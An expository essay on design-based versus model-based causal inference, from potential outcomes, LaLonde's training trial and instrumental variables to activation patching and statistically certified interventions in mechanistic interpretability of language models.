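# Design-based and model-based causal inference applied to claims about the inner workings of AI models

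## Design-based and model-based causal claims

A causal claim holds that changing one thing would change another. Statisticians and economists justify such claims from data in two ways. A design-based justification relies on knowledge of the process that decided who got the treatment, such as a lottery or an administrative cut-off. A model-based justification relies on assumptions about how the outcomes come about, usually written as an equation. Most applied work mixes the two, and *Design‑ versus model‑based inference* (2026), an introductory note, advises analysts to make clear which one their claim mainly depends on.

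The distinction developed in work on farm trials, sample surveys and job-training programmes, but it applies equally to a newer kind of causal claim, about what goes on inside AI models. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of trained networks. It exists because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes. Researchers in the field conclude that part of a network causes a particular behaviour, or that the network represents a particular concept. One objection to treating their results like those of a clinical trial is that nobody can assign the insides of a model at random. Whether the objection holds depends on exactly what would be assigned, which is hard to judge without stating the statistical ideas precisely.

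### Potential outcomes and the lottery

*For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (Rubin, 2008) sets out the standard vocabulary. A unit is a physical object at a particular time, such as a patient on a given day. A treatment is an action that someone could carry out on the unit or withhold, a requirement Rubin summarizes as "No causation without manipulation". Each unit has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value the outcome would take with treatment, and Y(0) is the value it would take without. The causal effect on the unit is the comparison of the two, usually their difference. Only one of the two can be observed, because the patient either takes the drug or does not.

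Take four people who might attend a training course, and their scores out of ten on a later test.

| Person | Score with training, Y(1) | Score without, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The average effect is 2. That average is the estimand, the quantity the study is meant to estimate. Other estimands are possible for the same people, such as the average effect on A and B alone, which is 2.5.

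The course has two places. Whoever attends, the analyst will see only four of the eight scores. The simplest estimate of the average effect is the mean score of the two who attended minus the mean score of the two who did not. How good that estimate is depends on the assignment mechanism, the process that decides which unit gets which treatment. Rubin writes it as a probability, Pr(W | X, Y(0), Y(1)), where W is the list of who gets which treatment and X is background facts such as age. Suppose the mechanism is a fair draw, so that each of the six possible pairs has a one-in-six chance of attending.

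| Who attends | Mean of those attending | Mean of the others | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| A, C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A, D | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| B, C | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| B, D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, D | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The six estimates add up to 12, so they average 2. Statisticians call the difference in means unbiased under this mechanism. This result depends only on the draw being independent of the scores in the first table. It holds regardless of what else affects the scores, and whether or not the course helps everyone equally (here it does not).

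If the organiser instead picks A and B because they look strongest, the estimate is 5.5. Of this, 2.5 points are the average effect on A and B, and the other 3 are the gap between the two pairs that would have existed without any course. The organiser's rule produces 5.5 every time, while a fair draw produces it only one time in six and the other draws offset it.

Unlike the organiser's choice, the draw supplies exogenous variation, meaning differences in treatment that arise independently of what the outcomes would have been. In Rubin's notation, the potential outcomes drop out of the formula for treatment assignment, leaving Pr(W | X), and each unit's chance of treatment lies strictly between zero and one. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) points out that one cannot state this condition without mentioning the outcome, because treatment has to be independent of something.

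The draw also determines how far off a single estimate is likely to be. Jerzy Neyman worked this out in 1923 for crop varieties on plots of land. The English translation, Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, pictures an urn for each variety, with one ball per plot showing the unknown yield that the variety would have there. When someone takes a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from the others, since a plot grows one variety at a time. In the notation of Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling-Based versus Design-Based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, the variance of the estimate for two people on the course and two off it is

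S₁²/2 + S₀²/2 − S_θ²/4,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the two columns of potential scores and S_θ² is the variance of the individual effects. Here that comes to 3.33 + 2.33 − 0.17 = 5.5, a standard deviation of about 2.3, and the six estimates in the table have exactly this spread. With four people, then, the method is right on average and not much use on any one occasion. The last term depends on the difference between two scores of the same person, which nobody sees, so analysts usually drop it and accept an interval that is slightly too wide. Neyman thought this a defect. Lin, Dudoit and colleagues (2024), in *From urn models to box models*, found that four later textbooks took a more cheerful view of it.

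Being right on average is also weaker than identification. An estimand is identified when the assumptions and the data together allow only one value for it. In an infinitely large population, a fair draw balances the two groups exactly, so the difference in means equals the average effect. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that no draw guarantees such balance in a finite group, so even a perfect experiment leaves a range of values possible. If A and B attend the course, the visible scores are 10, 8, 5 and 2. If the four missing scores can be anything from 0 to 10, the average effect can be anywhere between −2.25 and 7.75. The lottery adds a probability statement about how unbalanced the groups are.

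Economists often use a looser convention, under which an effect is identified if one could compute it from the results of all possible draws together. Kline and Masten object that nobody can ever have those data, because only one draw can happen. They show that under this convention, even a study whose assignment depended on the outcomes would identify every effect, as long as each treatment had some chance of occurring.

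### The same effect from an equation

Suppose the organiser did pick A and B, so that there is no lottery to appeal to. A model-based analyst looks for an equation instead. Say the four people took the same test a year earlier and scored 7, 5, 4 and 1. The analyst assumes that

score = earlier score + g + τ × (1 if the person attended, otherwise 0),

where g is the gain that a year brings to anyone and τ is the effect of the course. C and D stayed away and gained one point each, so g is 1. A and B gained three points each, so τ is 2. This is the right answer, from the same four scores whose raw difference was 5.5.

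It is right partly by luck. The equation implies that A would have scored 8 without the course and that C would have scored 7 with it, but the true scores are 7 and 6. These errors cancel in the average. Checking the equation against the data could not have revealed them, because it fits all four observed scores perfectly.

A rival equation fits the scores equally well. Under this equation, people who scored 5 or more last year would have gained three points without the course, and people who scored lower would have gained one. τ is then zero, meaning the course had no effect. The scores can't show which equation is true, so choosing between them requires an argument about how people learn. An analyst who leaves out the earlier score gets an estimate of 5.5 again, because the earlier gap between the pairs is counted as an effect of training.

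Rubin objects that regression equations of this kind mix assumptions about the outcomes with assumptions about the assignment, which are often hidden in a remark about the error term. The equation above describes how scores grow, but it also assumes that the organiser had no private information about who was about to improve. With these assumptions, it yields a prediction even for a fifth person who never entered the draw, which a lottery alone does not. As *Design‑ versus model‑based inference* notes, a trial among volunteers does not by itself reveal the effect on people who would not volunteer.

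### Two meanings of "design-based"

Economists mostly use "design-based" for studies with a credible source of exogenous variation. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) applies it to work that features a real or natural experiment and makes a detailed case for reading the result causally. One example is a study of public housing in Chicago, where the city scheduled demolitions in a way unrelated to the characteristics of the buildings or their residents. The paper's examples of work without such a design include older research on schools, which often found that children in smaller classes did worse, probably because schools put struggling children in small classes.

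Card (2022), in *Design-Based Research in Empirical Microeconomics*, writes that design-based studies typically use only one simple equation for the outcome of interest, whereas model-based studies specify how all the factors behind it arise. Chen (2025), in *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression*, distinguishes design-based studies, which model the assignment of treatment, from model-based studies, which model the potential outcomes. Economists still disagree about how much researchers lose by taking the design-based approach.

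In an older usage among statisticians, the two terms describe where the randomness comes from. In design-based inference, the potential outcomes are fixed numbers, like the eight scores in the first table, and only the assignment is random. A confidence interval then describes the results other random assignments would have produced. Model-based inference takes its randomness from an imaginary infinite population or from an error term. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) call these "largely allegorical notions" in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*. Abadie and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of a researcher who has data on all fifty American states. The researcher has no larger population of states to generalise to, but still does not know what a given state's crime rate would have been under a different gun law.

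The two meanings coincide in a randomised trial but can differ elsewhere. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026) holds the potential outcomes fixed and treats only assignment as random, but allows a unit's chance of assignment to depend on its potential outcomes. This is design-based in the statisticians' sense, without any exogenous variation. Conversely, an economist with an excellent natural experiment may compute standard errors as though the people in it were a sample from an infinite population, which is design-based only in the economists' sense. The economists' sense matters more for claims about AI models, because the main doubt is usually whether a comparison isolates the component in question, rather than how wide the interval is. Both senses appeal to knowledge of the assignment mechanism.

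### What a lottery leaves to assumption

The first table gave each person exactly two possible scores, and this was already an assumption about the world. Rubin named it the stable unit treatment value assumption. It has two parts:

1. No interference: one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment that other units get.
2. No hidden versions: everything that counts as the treatment produces the same outcome in a given unit.

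If A borrows B's notes, A's score without the course depends on whether B attended, so the table needs more columns. If the course has a good teacher on Mondays and a poor one on Thursdays, a student has no single "score with training".

Aronow and colleagues use a household of two to show that a properly randomised experiment can give a misleading answer. Unknown to the researcher, each person votes if and only if the other receives the treatment, say a reminder. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide which of the two gets it, the person with the reminder never votes and the other always does, so the estimated effect is −1. If the coin decides instead whether both or neither get a reminder, the effect is +1. With a separate coin for each person, it is 0 on average. Each number is a correct average over the draws that its design allows, but none of them is "the effect of a reminder", because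 the treatment is poorly described. If the researcher defines it as "the housemate gets a reminder", the effect is +1 under any design that gives each person some chance of both conditions.

Their weaker alternative requires only that outcomes be stable across the assignments that the design could produce. Rubin's assumption requires stability across every feasible assignment, including those that the experiment never makes, so no data from the experiment can distinguish the two assumptions. In an earlier version of the paper, Aronow and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters with two candidates for one job. Training only one of them wins that person the job, an effect of 1. Training both leaves each with half a job, the same as if neither had trained. Even a flawless trial of training one candidate would therefore mislead a government that planned to train both.

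So design-based work also makes an assumption about the world. It still differs from model-based work, because an outcome equation normally needs the same assumption plus one about its functional form. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) makes this comparison directly. If people share resources with their friends and the equation has no term for that, the equation may be wrong, but the independence of the random assignment still holds for any two people who are not friends.

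### What a language model computes

To apply these ideas to an AI model, we need some sense of what inside it can be assigned. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind most language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the end, it converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

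Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. A head takes information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a result to the current one, and only in this way can one word affect how the model processes another. The second part, a feed-forward network made up of neurons, handles each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that the vector after layer ℓ is a running sum, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes in essentials as

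h(ℓ) = h(0) + all the updates from the heads and feed-forward networks of layers 1 to ℓ.

This running sum is the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The final vector at any position is the sum of a starting vector and 64 updates, two per layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole text.

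Later components take the running sum as their input, so a change to one term can alter what all of them receive. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the space defined by the 4,096 numbers, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. A concept therefore need not correspond to any single number, and researchers often look for a direction, a line through the space, instead.

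A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one text to the next. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so a component such as an attention head has a new activation for every text. Researchers can change an activation during a run, for example by activation patching, which replaces it with the value from another run. They can also edit weights, but to vary how a component came to have its weights, they would have to vary the training.

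The four-person course suggests three questions to ask of any study of these objects: what was assigned, who or what assigned it, and independently of what. In the course with a lottery, the organiser's draw assigned the two places independently of the eight potential scores. Suppose instead that a researcher feeds a model polite and rude requests, finds that a certain head is more active on the rude ones, and concludes that this head makes the model refuse. The researcher assigned the requests, perhaps at random, but nobody assigned the head's activation, which varied along with everything else that rudeness changes in the network.

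## What exogenous variation buys in economics, and what it leaves out

Economists in the early 1980s mostly had the same problem as the researcher with the rude requests. The things they wanted to study, such as schooling or union membership, varied along with much else, and they tried to remove the other influences by adding variables to a regression equation. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that the answer depended on which variables an author chose to add. He wrote that applied economists would fit many equations, perhaps thousands, and publish the one they liked, and that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously."

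Leamer's example is a regression across 44 American states in 1950, which implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He imagined researchers with different convictions, who would each insist on some of the explanatory variables and drop or combine the others as they pleased. A researcher who was sure only that punishment mattered could get any estimate from 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented per execution, while one who blamed poverty could get anything from 25.6 murders prevented to 12.4 caused. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data about deterrence was too fragile to believe.

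More data of the same kind would not have helped, for a reason he explains with a farm. Suppose that

yield = α + β × fertiliser + γ × light + other influences,

and that the farmer does not measure light. If plots with one more unit of fertiliser also tend to get r more units of light, a regression of yield on fertiliser estimates β + γr instead of β. The farmer's uncertainty about β then has two parts, S + M. S is the sampling variance, which shrinks as the number of plots grows. M is the variance of the farmer's beliefs about the bias γr, and it stays the same however many plots there are, because the data contain no information about the bias. Leamer compares this to measuring the width of a coin by giving rulers to a room full of volunteers. Filling three more rooms halves the standard error, but anyone who wants the true width should buy a micrometer.

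Random assignment makes r zero on average and so reduces M to zero or nearly zero. Leamer would not accept that M is exactly zero. In his example, the technician assigning the fertiliser uses a calculator that overheats in the sun and gives faulty numbers, and as a result all the fertiliser goes to the shaded plots.

Leamer's own remedy was to report the whole range of results that a wide set of assumptions allows. McAleer, Pagan and Volker, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, replied that this range depends on arbitrary choices, much like the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. A range also does little to help a researcher who finds it too wide. Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, note that sensitivity checks can expose a weak study but rarely suggest how to do a better one.

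### A trial as a yardstick

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, measured how badly the usual methods did. The National Supported Work Demonstration offered a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts, former offenders, school dropouts and women on welfare. The programme's managers randomly assigned qualified applicants to get a job or join a control group. LaLonde compared the two groups' later earnings and put the gain at $851 a year for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars. He then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have to do. Some of the results for men were as follows.

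| Method | Trial's control group | Household panel | Population survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Adjusted for all observed variables, including 1975 earnings | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

The men in the surveys were much better off than the trainees. In 1975, those in the household panel earned $19,056 on average and the trainees $3,066. Adjustment removed most of this gap, but even the fullest adjustment implied that the programme made men poorer. The comparison of earnings growth comes closer to the trial's result, but LaLonde thought economists would have had good reason not to report it, because the trainees' earnings had fallen just before they enrolled and would probably have recovered somewhat without the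 programme. He also tried a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which adds a second equation to predict who enrols. For men it gave estimates from −$1,333 to $213, depending on the comparison group and on which variables he left out of the earnings equation.

The $886 benchmark has a standard error of $476, so some doubt remains about whether men gained at all, and around three in ten participants missed the interview scheduled for the 27th month. But the analyst's choice of method hardly affects the estimate with the trial's own control group, whereas it can change the sign with the survey groups.

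LaLonde also asked whether an economist could have spotted the bad estimates without the trial. An obvious check is whether the two groups earned about the same before the programme. One group of women from the household panel easily met this test, earning an average of $937 in 1975 against the trainees' $895. Yet comparing the trainees with this group gave an estimated effect of about $3,000, roughly three and a half times the trial's estimate. The estimate was too high because the panel women's earnings grew by only $665 over the next four years, while those of the trial's control group grew by $2,942 without the programme. An economist could not have seen this difference in growth from the 1975 figures.

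Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalyzed the data using four decades of newer methods. They worked mainly with a subset of 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings are also on record, for whom the trial gives an effect of $1,794. The newer methods depend on two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every trainee has counterparts in the comparison group with the same recorded characteristics. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who trained is unrelated to what they would have earned without training. Analysts can check for overlap and, if necessary, discard people who have no counterpart. They can't check unconfoundedness directly, because nobody observed what the trainees would have earned without training.

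With the population survey as the comparison group, several modern methods came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794. After Imbens and Xu discarded poorly matched people, the estimates were closer to one another and to the trial's estimate for the remaining men. With the household panel, discarding poor matches also brought the estimates closer together, but they were negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining men was $306. These estimates were imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. Imbens and Xu then used earnings in 1975, before the programme, as the outcome. The true effect on those earnings must be zero, but every method that used a survey comparison group estimated a large negative effect. Imbens and Xu suspect that the well-known successes with the population survey have given researchers false confidence. Agreement among methods shows only that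 they are estimating the same adjusted difference, which may not be the programme's effect.

They think such data can still be useful. A survey of Massachusetts lottery players, with six years of earnings from before the win, passes the same kind of test. But without a trial to compare against, the case for a causal estimate has to rest on how people came to be treated.

### Dividing 200 by 0.4

This concern with where the treatment comes from is the core of what economists call the credibility revolution. In the 1980s, about 15% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, used the word "causal" or "causality". According to Hull and colleagues, nearly half now deal with causal questions. When economists could not run a trial, they looked for natural experiments, which are events or rules that happen to supply exogenous variation. David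 Card, for instance, studied Miami after the Mariel boatlift brought in many Cuban migrants, and found little effect on the wages and employment of the workers already there.

Often the event shifts the treatment for only some people. Say a city holds a lottery among applicants for a training course. Winners are offered a place, which they may turn down, and some losers get into the course another way. Attendance is 60% among winners and 20% among losers, so the offer raises it by 40 percentage points. A year later, winners earn $200 more than losers on average.

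The lottery assigned offers, but people decided for themselves whether to attend, so comparing attendees with non-attendees would bring back LaLonde's problem. The analyst instead divides the offer's effect on the outcome by its effect on attendance, which gives 200 / 0.4 = 500. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the offer as the instrument.

The division works because the applicants are of three kinds. Twenty per cent attend with or without an offer, 40% never attend, and the remaining 40% attend only if they get one. If the offer affects earnings only by changing attendance, it makes no difference to the first two groups. The whole $200 must come from the third group, known as compliers:

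0.4 × (average effect on compliers) = 200.

So attending is worth $500 to compliers on average. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved the general result in 1994 and named the quantity the local average treatment effect, or LATE. The calculation gives no information about the other 60%, because they do the same thing whether or not they win. Nobody can list the compliers, since a winner who attends might have attended anyway.

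The calculation still needs several assumptions.

1. The offer is random. Here the lottery ensures it.
2. The offer changes attendance. The data show that it does.
3. The offer acts only through attendance, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the letter also encourages people to look for better jobs and adds $80 to everyone's earnings, course or no course. The true effect on compliers is then (200 − 80) / 0.4 = $300. The division has turned a leak of $80 into an error of $200.
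4. The offer puts nobody off attending, a condition called monotonicity. Suppose it draws in 50% of applicants and drives away 10%, which again comes to 0.4. If the course is worth $500 to each of the first group and $1,000 to each of the second, the offer raises average earnings by 0.5 × 500 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $150, and the division gives $375. That is less than the effect on anyone in either group.
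5. One person's offer does not affect another person's earnings.

A fair draw doesn't guarantee the last three, which are claims about how people behave. *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) discusses them using a study by Angrist, who used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate the effect of military service on men's later earnings. The lottery numbers were random, but some men may have stayed in education to get a deferment, and education can itself affect earnings. The compliers were the men who served only because of their number. They are the right people to study if a government wants to compensate unwilling conscripts, but they are only part of the relevant population if it is considering a universal draft.

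We can read the rude requests the same way, treating rudeness as the offer and the attention head's activation as attendance. But the division would be misleading, because rudeness can affect the model's answer through many other components, which violates the exclusion restriction.

### The case against

It may seem odd to want an average effect, estimated from one lottery in one city, for a group of people nobody can list. Angus Deaton, whom Imbens quotes at length, wrote in 2009 that he found it "hard to make any sense of the LATE". In his view, economists were letting their method determine which effect they estimated, then claiming it was the one they had been looking for. Heckman and Sergio Urzua complained in the same year that such estimates are "often very difficult to interpret as an answer to an interesting economic question".

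Part of their objection is that a trial can measure an effect without explaining it. The city's course might raise earnings because it teaches a skill or because its organiser telephones employers. Either would produce the $500, but the city needs to know which it was before it stops the calls to save money. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2017) argues that trials should be one part of a programme that discovers why things work. In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that Rubin taught him in 1985 how remarkable it is that an experiment can measure an effect without any account of its mechanism. Gelman still accepts the point but has come to think that such an effect is rarely useful by itself. One of his readers gives the example of cholesterol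 drugs. Doctors decide whether to raise the dose based on how far a patient's cholesterol has fallen. Trials that recorded only deaths and heart attacks would have shown that the drugs work on average, but doctors would not have learned from them to use cholesterol levels to adjust the dose.

A second complaint is that an estimate may not apply to other places or people. Economists say that an estimate has internal validity if it is credible for the population studied, and external validity if it also applies to the population someone wants to make a decision about. Deaton and Cartwright write that a trial's estimate applies only to the trial sample, and that any extension needs a justification. Neither the trial nor a repeat of it supplies that justification. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues ran randomised evaluations of one education programme in two places, got different average effects,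 and suggested that the effects differed because the children had started with different reading abilities. Deaton objected that the randomisation did not support this explanation, and Imbens concedes that he was formally right. Random assignment justified the estimated effect in each place, but it could not justify the explanation for the difference because reading ability had not been randomly assigned.

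Economists also have questions that no available experiment can answer. Imbens himself lists the effects of macroeconomic policy, of mergers, and of changes large enough to shift prices throughout an economy. As in the example of two candidates for one job, a lottery for single places on a course cannot show what would happen if the city trained everyone. For these questions economists build structural models, equations that describe how people and firms make choices, and use them to predict the result of an untried policy. The equations may be wrong, but without any, economists have no prediction. Deaton and Cartwright warn that unless researchers are willing to make assumptions, "all the credibility of RCTs is for naught".

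Charles Manski's criticism applies to both camps. In 2003 he formulated what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) restates: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The training lottery shows how quickly the assumptions can accumulate.

| Claim | What it assumes besides the random offer |
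|---|---|
| The offer raised earnings by $200 on average among these applicants | One person's offer does not affect another's earnings |
| Attending raised compliers' earnings by $500 | Also, the offer acts only through attendance and puts nobody off |
| Attending would raise every applicant's earnings by $500 on average | Also, the others would gain as much as the compliers |
| The course would do the same in another city | Also, whatever makes it work is present there |
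| The course works by teaching a skill | A model of how the course changes earnings |

A researcher who starts with the second claim and ends up at the fourth without acknowledging the change is engaging in what Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls wishful extrapolation. Manski would rather keep the original question and accept a range as the answer. If the city wants the average effect on all applicants, and nobody could plausibly lose more than $500 or gain more than $1,000 by attending, then the average lies between 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 500 = −$100 and 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 1,000 = $800. The lottery and the stated assumptions don't support a narrower range.

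### The replies

Imbens accepts reporting a range but thinks that reporting only the range can hide useful information. In an example like his, half the patients in a drug trial refuse the drug. In one version, 25% of the refusers survive and the drug lowers survival among those who take it by 25 percentage points. In another, 75% of the refusers survive and the drug raises survival among those who take it by 25 points. If nothing is known about how the refusers would respond to the drug, the average effect on all patients lies between −25 and +25 points in both versions, but a health minister would still want to know which trial had taken place. Imbens therefore recommends also reporting the local effect, here the effect on those who take the drug, separately from any whole-population estimate that needs further assumptions. He does not claim that these compliers are the people anyone set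 out to study, only that they are the people for whom there is a credible answer.

His main reply separates the choice of question from the choice of method. He shares the worry that researchers will neglect important questions because no experiment fits them, and notes that scientists came to accept that smoking causes lung cancer without a trial on people. But when an experiment can answer the question, he sees nothing to gain from letting people choose their own treatment. Imperfect compliance and missing interviews affect observational studies too. He also notes that neither Deaton nor Heckman and Urzua gave an example of an observational study that improved on a feasible experiment. This seems right, but it leaves most of the critics' case unanswered, because they objected mainly to the choice of questions.

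The two sides are closer on external validity than their language suggests. Imbens imagines officials in California who are considering smaller class sizes and can consult a randomised experiment in Tennessee, a natural experiment in Israel and a study of chance variation in pupil numbers in Connecticut. None of these answers the question for California, but he would let all three change his mind to some degree. He is more cautious about accumulating observational studies of one kind because, like the rulers in Leamer's room, they may agree simply because they share a bias, in this case that people select themselves into treatment in the same way everywhere.

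The most constructive reply is to make structural models face experiments. Imbens sketches how this could work for a rise of one dollar in the price of some product. In his model the effect on a state's average demand is

effect = β₁ + β₂ × average income,

so that people in richer states react differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers estimate β₁ = −10 and β₂ = 0.1 from ordinary market data in Connecticut, with income in thousands of dollars. Tennessee's average income is 40, so the model predicts that demand there will fall by 6 units. A randomised experiment in Tennessee can test that. If demand falls by only 2, the model is wrong and its other predictions lose their support, while the experimental result is unaffected. If demand does fall by 6, there is a better case for trusting the model about California, where the average income is 60 and it predicts a fall of 4.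 Simply copying the Tennessee result would have given 6.

Imbens cites studies in which economists combined structural models with experimental data on Mexico's Progresa programme, welfare recipients in Canada and teachers' absences. Deaton writes in a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, that proponents and critics of trials have learned from one another, at least to an extent.

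Passing such a test supports a model less than it seems to, because a rival model can pass it too. A model in which income makes no difference, with β₁ = −6 and β₂ = 0, also predicts a fall of 6 in Tennessee, and it predicts the same fall in California. One experiment determines only one combination of β₁ and β₂, so researchers have to assume the rest. A second experiment, in a state with a different average income, would distinguish these two models, though other models would still fit both results. A good design identifies the effect of a specified treatment in a specified population. Researchers need a model to explain why the effect occurs or to say where else it would hold, and experiments can rule out some models without showing which one is right.

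## Editing activations as a randomised experiment

When the researcher used rude requests, the attention head's activation changed along with the rest of the network. Anyone with a copy of the model can instead set the head's activation directly. They run the model on a rude request and store the head's output. Then they run it on a polite request, replace the head's output with the stored one, and let every later component compute as usual. If the model now refuses the polite request, the change in the head's activation caused the refusal.

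Activation patching, which edits a model's activations, spread after Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to score the neurons and attention heads of language models, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). For activations, it answers the objection that nobody can assign the insides of a model at random. The researcher sets the activation's value and can choose it with a random number generator, whose output is independent of what the model would have answered.

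### Mary, John and the drink

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The outcome measure is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averages 3.56, and the model scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

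Each sentence has a counterpart with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so that no name is the obvious answer. If a researcher copies a head's activation from the counterpart into the run on the original sentence, later components no longer receive whatever the head had computed about Mary and John. A large fall in the logit difference then indicates that the head mattered.

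Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found. They found 26 heads, which they describe as carrying out three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

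In the four-person training course, the analyst saw only four of the eight scores, but an analyst who edits activations can observe the outcome both with and without the edit. The unit is one run of the model on one prompt. The weights are fixed and the calculation involves no chance, so a second run with one activation changed differs from the first only because of the edit. For a given prompt and edit, the causal effect is the difference between the outcomes of the two runs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, remarks that counterfactuals are hard to obtain in clinical trials but easy to obtain in neural networks.

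Rubin's two conditions are also easier to meet. The software starts afresh on each prompt, so an edit in one run cannot affect the outcome of another. Hidden versions of the treatment need more care, because researchers may use the same words for different edits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the instruction "zero out this head". A natural way to program it is to set part of the attention layer's output to zero, but the layer has mixed its heads together by then, so the edit removes part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct implementation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

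Even with a correct program, researchers must choose what to put in place of the head's output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual average, so they used averages instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows a case in which zeroing a head that supports the correct word raises the model's score for that word. "Removing the head" can therefore mean several different treatments, and researchers need to report which one they used.

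### From one prompt to a population

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that researchers usually want to know an edit's average effect over a distribution of prompts, not just its effect on one prompt, and that they estimate this average from a sample. The effects vary a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts or changed the settings of the circuit search, they obtained very different circuits for the same behaviour. They note that researchers seldom report any measure of this uncertainty.

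Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies the missing statistics. The framework asks the researcher to state two distributions before starting. One is the distribution of inputs, D. The other, Π, is the intervention distribution, the rule for sampling edits. Each run gets a score Y between 0 and 1, and the estimand is the average score over both distributions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with input X drawn from D and edit I drawn from Π.

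When the edit restores clean activations to a run on a corrupted prompt, a suitable score is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 counts as 0 or 1.

The researcher then draws prompts and edits at random and averages the scores. No assumption about how the network works is necessary to justify the estimate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says how many runs are enough. For a margin of ε and a permitted error rate of δ,

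n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 runs. The number is the same for a network of any size, because the formula uses only the range of the score. A researcher who scans many components and reports the best needs more runs. To cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, the researcher can divide δ by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 runs per head.

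The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. A researcher who checks the interval after every run and stops when it looks favourable has many chances to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, with about 3% for the first run, 0.8% for the second and less for each later run. The resulting intervals are valid however often anyone checks them, but they are wide. The margin is 0.109 after 738 runs, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

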